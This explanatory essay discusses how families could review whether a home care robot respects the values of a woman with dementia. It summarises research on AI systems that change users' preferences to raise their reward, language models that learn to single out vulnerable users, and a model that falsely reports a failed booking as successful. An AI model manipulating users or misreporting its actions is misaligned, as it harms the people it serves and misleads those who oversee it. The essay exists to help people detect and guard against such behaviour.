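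Sometimes the robot won't know which situation it is in. Suppose it hears a thud from the bathroom. If a missed fall is scored as a loss of 200 points and a false alarm as a loss of 2, an immediate alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fall is above about 1%. But at that threshold the robot could send 99 false alarms for every real fall, and Kubota and colleagues warn that carers who receive too many may stop reacting to real alarms. A carer's sleep matters too. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* hoped that a robot could get someone back to bed at night without disturbing the carer.

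The robot can usually spare half a minute to find out more. It stays outside the door and asks, "Anna, are you all right?" If she says she dropped the soap, it leaves her alone. If she doesn't answer, it asks once more, louder, and then calls for help. If she says she has fallen but doesn't want anyone to come, it tells her it is calling anyway and asks whom she would like called first.

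## Checking whether the robot follows the person's values

A robot that obeys all these rules can still be wrong about what Anna wants. Suppose it has concluded that she prefers a flannel to a shower, and has brought her one every evening for three months. If she were recovering from an operation, someone could ask her once the anaesthetic had worn off. But Anna has dementia, so she may never be able to look back with a clear mind and confirm that the robot was right. She may say on a good morning that she likes the flannel, but after three months her answer could reflect what she has got used to.

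### Five imperfect measures

Without a known right answer, reviewers can compare several measures that go wrong for different reasons.

| Measure | How reviewers could use it for Anna | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what she said while capable | Hide some of her dated statements from the robot and see whether it predicts them | Her views may have changed, and she wrote little about everyday care |
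| Agreement with independent informants | Ask her sister, who hasn't seen the robot's estimates, what Anna would want | Relatives misjudge too, and may all make the same mistake |
| Stability on retest | Ask Anna the same question on several mornings | She may repeat a habit, or an answer she picked up from the robot |
| Distress and refusals | Count her protests and note what happened before each one | She may stop protesting because she has given up |
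| Review of contested decisions | Examine every case in which somebody objected | Nobody objects to a mistake that nobody notices |

The first two measures need evidence that the robot hasn't already used. If Anna's daughter told the robot that her mother is modest, the daughter's later agreement with the robot on this point adds no new evidence.

Reviewers can catch some unnoticed mistakes by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions. A robot that makes 20 small decisions a day makes about 600 a month. Suppose an outside reviewer reads the log of 30 of them and can recognise a wrong decision. If 10% of all the decisions were wrong, the reviewer would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% were wrong, the chance would be 45%. A monthly sample of this size would therefore reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones.

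Refusals are the easiest measure to misread, because they can fall for different reasons. Suppose Anna refused 24 of 30 evening showers in October and only 6 of 30 in December. Her carer may have started heating the bathroom. The robot may have learned to ask only on evenings when she was likely to agree. Or Anna may have learned that if she says no, the robot will just ask again the next morning. To tell which explanation is right, reviewers need to know the room temperature, how many times the robot asked, and her first answer each time. If she still usually says no at first and agrees only when asked a third time, the robot is wearing her down.

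### How a robot can change the preferences it is learning

Several of these measures would also look good if the robot had changed Anna's preferences to match its own estimates. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. In the usual model, a machine's action a takes the world from one state, s, to the next, s′, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probability

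T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The score, R_θ(s, a, s′), also depends on θ. The same shower could score badly for an Anna who minds being seen undressed and well for one who has stopped minding, so the designer has to choose which Anna's score counts.

If a robot is scored at each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, it can raise its total score by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. The first exposure lowers the system's score by 100 points, but each later one raises it by 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets its highest score by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

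A robot rewarded for compliance could treat Anna in the same way. In an invented example, it scores 0 each evening if it accepts her refusal. If it nags, it loses 2 points on each of the first ten evenings, when she argues, and gains 1 point every evening after that, when she gives in. Nagging scores −16 over two weeks but +60 over 90 evenings, so a robot that maximised its three-month total would nag.

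Scoring the robot only on the near future would remove this incentive but could create others. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later reduces trust. Similarly, a robot scored only on whether Anna showers tonight would have an incentive to tell her that her sister was coming.

The system could instead score everything by the person's original preferences. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them and draw him back if he lost interest. Updating the system with his latest answers might not help, because he would ask for more of the same. This is the main weakness of retesting Anna, since her answers may be steady only because the robot has kept her preferences from changing.

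Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. The most cautious allows the system to influence the person only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. For Anna, warming the bathroom would probably pass this test, while serving real ham would fail because the vegetarian Anna would object. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Each of the eight either risks influencing the person in ways they wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may be of little use.

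The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows each version of the person's preferences, so they show that these failures are possible, not how common they are. Doing nothing is a poor standard for a care robot, because Anna may go thirsty if nobody reminds her to drink. Her preferences will also change as her dementia progresses, whatever the robot does.

Even careful questions can influence Anna. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should regulate how AI systems shape people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as fixed. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if their initial preference was weak. If Anna has no strong view about flannels and showers, choosing the flannel on Monday may make her like it more by Friday. That would do her no harm, but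 reviewers shouldn't take Friday's answer as proof that the robot was right on Monday.

### Systems that single out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems with a therapy chatbot. Some users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while treating other users properly.

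In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

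No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. But it shows why Anna's family couldn't rely on good average results from a maker's customers, since people with dementia could be the small group the system treats differently. Reviewers need to read Anna's own conversations and should compare what the robot told her with what it did, for example by checking her daughter's phone when the robot says it has sent a message.

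### Why the robot can't rely on her face

Kubota and colleagues cite evidence against using face analysis in dementia, though a camera that recognised distress might get round the problem of unreliable answers. Their evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which used pictures of older people in varying degrees of pain. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* explains that the study compared the results of face-analysis programs with those of human experts.

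Members of the same team extended the work in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). They tested seven programs on 688 pictures of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in long-term care. The programs had to find 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. The researchers counted a result as correct if the average error was at most 5% of the face's diagonal.

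All seven programs did worse on people with dementia than on healthy people, by between 8 and 22 percentage points. The program that did best on healthy people was correct for 91.8% of their pictures but only 70.2% of the pictures of people with dementia. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows. Retraining with pictures from the same group of older adults improved the results for everyone, but a gap remained.

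Finding these points is only a first step towards recognising an expression, so the figures don't measure how often a program would mistake distress for calm. Newer programs may do better, but their makers should have to show this on people with dementia. Age itself may also reduce accuracy. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* describes an analysis in which emotion-detection software was least accurate for older adults.

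These errors become more dangerous if the robot is rewarded whenever the software labels Anna calm, because it could then learn to favour situations in which the software overlooks her distress. Her carer's notes are a better check because the robot can't improve them by changing the camera angle.

### When someone else profits

A company can also gain by changing what Anna wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards its own goals and then appears to serve their wishes. Suppose the maker of Anna's robot earns a commission on ready meals. The robot suggests one brand every day until Anna gets used to it and starts asking for it. Her request would then look like evidence that the robot knows her tastes.

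Kubota and colleagues point out that a robot could have far more intimate information about a person than a website does. A cute appearance or a friendly personality can encourage someone to share secrets or buy things, and a maker could deliberately make the robot hard to turn off. They give the hypothetical example of a robot asking a user to buy a sponsor's meal kit and provide a credit card number. Someone with failing judgement would find such a request hard to resist or report. Anna's robot should therefore never sell or recommend anything that earns its maker money.

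### How a tracking bracelet came to serve the carers

A device can end up serving other people's priorities even when nobody profits from it. *Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care* (Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues, 2026) describes Robert Jenkins, an 83-year-old care home resident with moderate dementia. He is a composite character based on the team's research in a hospital unit and a care home in Ontario, Canada. He loves gardening. He also wanders between floors, so staff struggle to find him for his medicines and activities.

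The home introduces bracelets that show where residents are. It also hopes they will save staff time on paperwork and collect data for future algorithms. Mr Jenkins's daughter agrees at once. Mr Jenkins admires his "new watch" at first, but later tugs at it, takes it off and frowns when staff put it back on. One afternoon he turns away, shakes his head and clasps his hands together to stop the staff. One of them calms him down and puts the bracelet on his ankle instead, and he goes back to his plants.

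Simple measures can suggest that the problem is solved when it may not be. Mr Jenkins wears the bracelet, he has stopped protesting and his daughter approves. But he may have stopped only because he no longer notices it, and he gets almost no benefit from wearing it. The bracelet has a button that looks as if it would call for help, but the home hasn't connected it. The system can't find him if he leaves the building, and nobody has yet developed the algorithms that might predict a decline in his health.

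Liougas and colleagues argue that people too often dismiss such refusals as a symptom of dementia or a fault in the design. They recommend treating distress as a reason to reconsider consent, and respecting a refusal that persists, because residents don't need the bracelet to receive care. *Personalising Management of Behavioural and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Nursing Homes*, a Dutch study, shows that refusals can be respected. Three residents who disliked their tracking tags dropped out, although their legal representatives had to consent for them to take part.

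A composite case can't show how common the problem is, but *Deploying location tracking systems in dementia care*, by Grigorovich, Harvey and colleagues, describes similar tensions based on interviews with 47 people at a real care home. Residents often took off their tracking devices because of discomfort or privacy concerns, and relatives and other care partners overrode their wishes. People had expected live monitoring and fall detection, but the system provided neither, and the home eventually abandoned it.

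Bioethics Today's *AI Use in Dementia Care Requires Engagement with Patient and Caregiver Perspectives* (2026) attributes the trouble in Mr Jenkins's case to the lack of a clear, shared purpose. Without one, nobody could judge whether the bracelets were helping. Anna's family should therefore write down what each of the robot's functions is meant to do for her before they switch it on. "Anna is clean enough to stay healthy, and washes in a way she doesn't mind" would be a better goal than "Fewer missed showers", which the robot could achieve by nagging her.

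### A review routine for Anna's robot

The following routine is a proposal, and the numbers in it are starting points. Besides the record of evidence about Anna's values, the robot should log:

- every prompt, with its time, its exact wording and her first answer
- the options it offered her, and any it has stopped offering
- every message it sent or failed to send
- changes to its settings or software, and who made them.

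The person's carer should also record changes in medication, so that reviewers who notice a sudden drop in refusals can check whether a new sedative could explain it.

| Warning sign | What may be happening | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses less, but the robot prompts her more | It is wearing her down | Limit it to one prompt a day and see whether she still agrees |
| She tells the robot one thing and her sister another | She says whatever ends the conversation | Give more weight to what she says when the robot is out of the room |
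| She chooses between fewer things than she used to | The robot has stopped offering the others | Offer them again |
| She falls silent or leaves when the robot comes in | She is afraid of it, or has given up objecting | Keep it out of that room for a week |
| Her carer saves time, but nobody can name a benefit to Anna | The function serves the timetable | Switch it off unless someone can show a benefit |

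Anna's carer should look through the robot's log every week. Once a month, Anna, her daughter, her sister and the carer should discuss it on a morning when Anna is rested. Every three months, the independent advocate should read 30 of the robot's decisions, chosen at random, and spend some time with Anna. A hospital stay, a new medicine, a change of carer or a software update should lead to an extra review within days. The robot's maker should provide the logs but not judge the results.

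Reviewers also need some idea of what Anna would want without the robot's influence. On alternate weeks, her carer could take over the prompts about washing and meals, while the robot continued to give medicine reminders and call for help in emergencies. Alternating is better than comparing this month with the month before the robot arrived, because Anna's dementia will have progressed since then. If she asks for showers only in the weeks when the robot prompts her, the robot may be reminding her of something she wants or pressuring her, and the carer can ask her which. A week isn't long enough to undo a lasting change in her preferences, so finding no difference wouldn't prove the robot had no influence.

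If one function fails, the family should switch off that function first. *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (Liougas and Grigorovich, 2026) recommends pausing when the benefits remain hypothetical but the burdens are immediate. For Anna, three months would be long enough to expect some benefit. The family should remove the whole robot if she is still afraid of it after people have changed its behavior, if it has manipulated her for someone's profit, if its logs are unreliable, or if nobody has time to review them.

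Taking the robot away could upset her too. Kubota and colleagues warn that people can become so attached to a robot that losing it causes distress. Her distress wouldn't prove that the robot had respected her values, since people can also miss a companion who manipulated them. Unless the robot is dangerous, her carer could reduce its hours over a few weeks and keep up the parts of the routine she enjoys, such as the music. Before the carer removes it, someone has to take over her medicine reminders and make sure she can still call for help.
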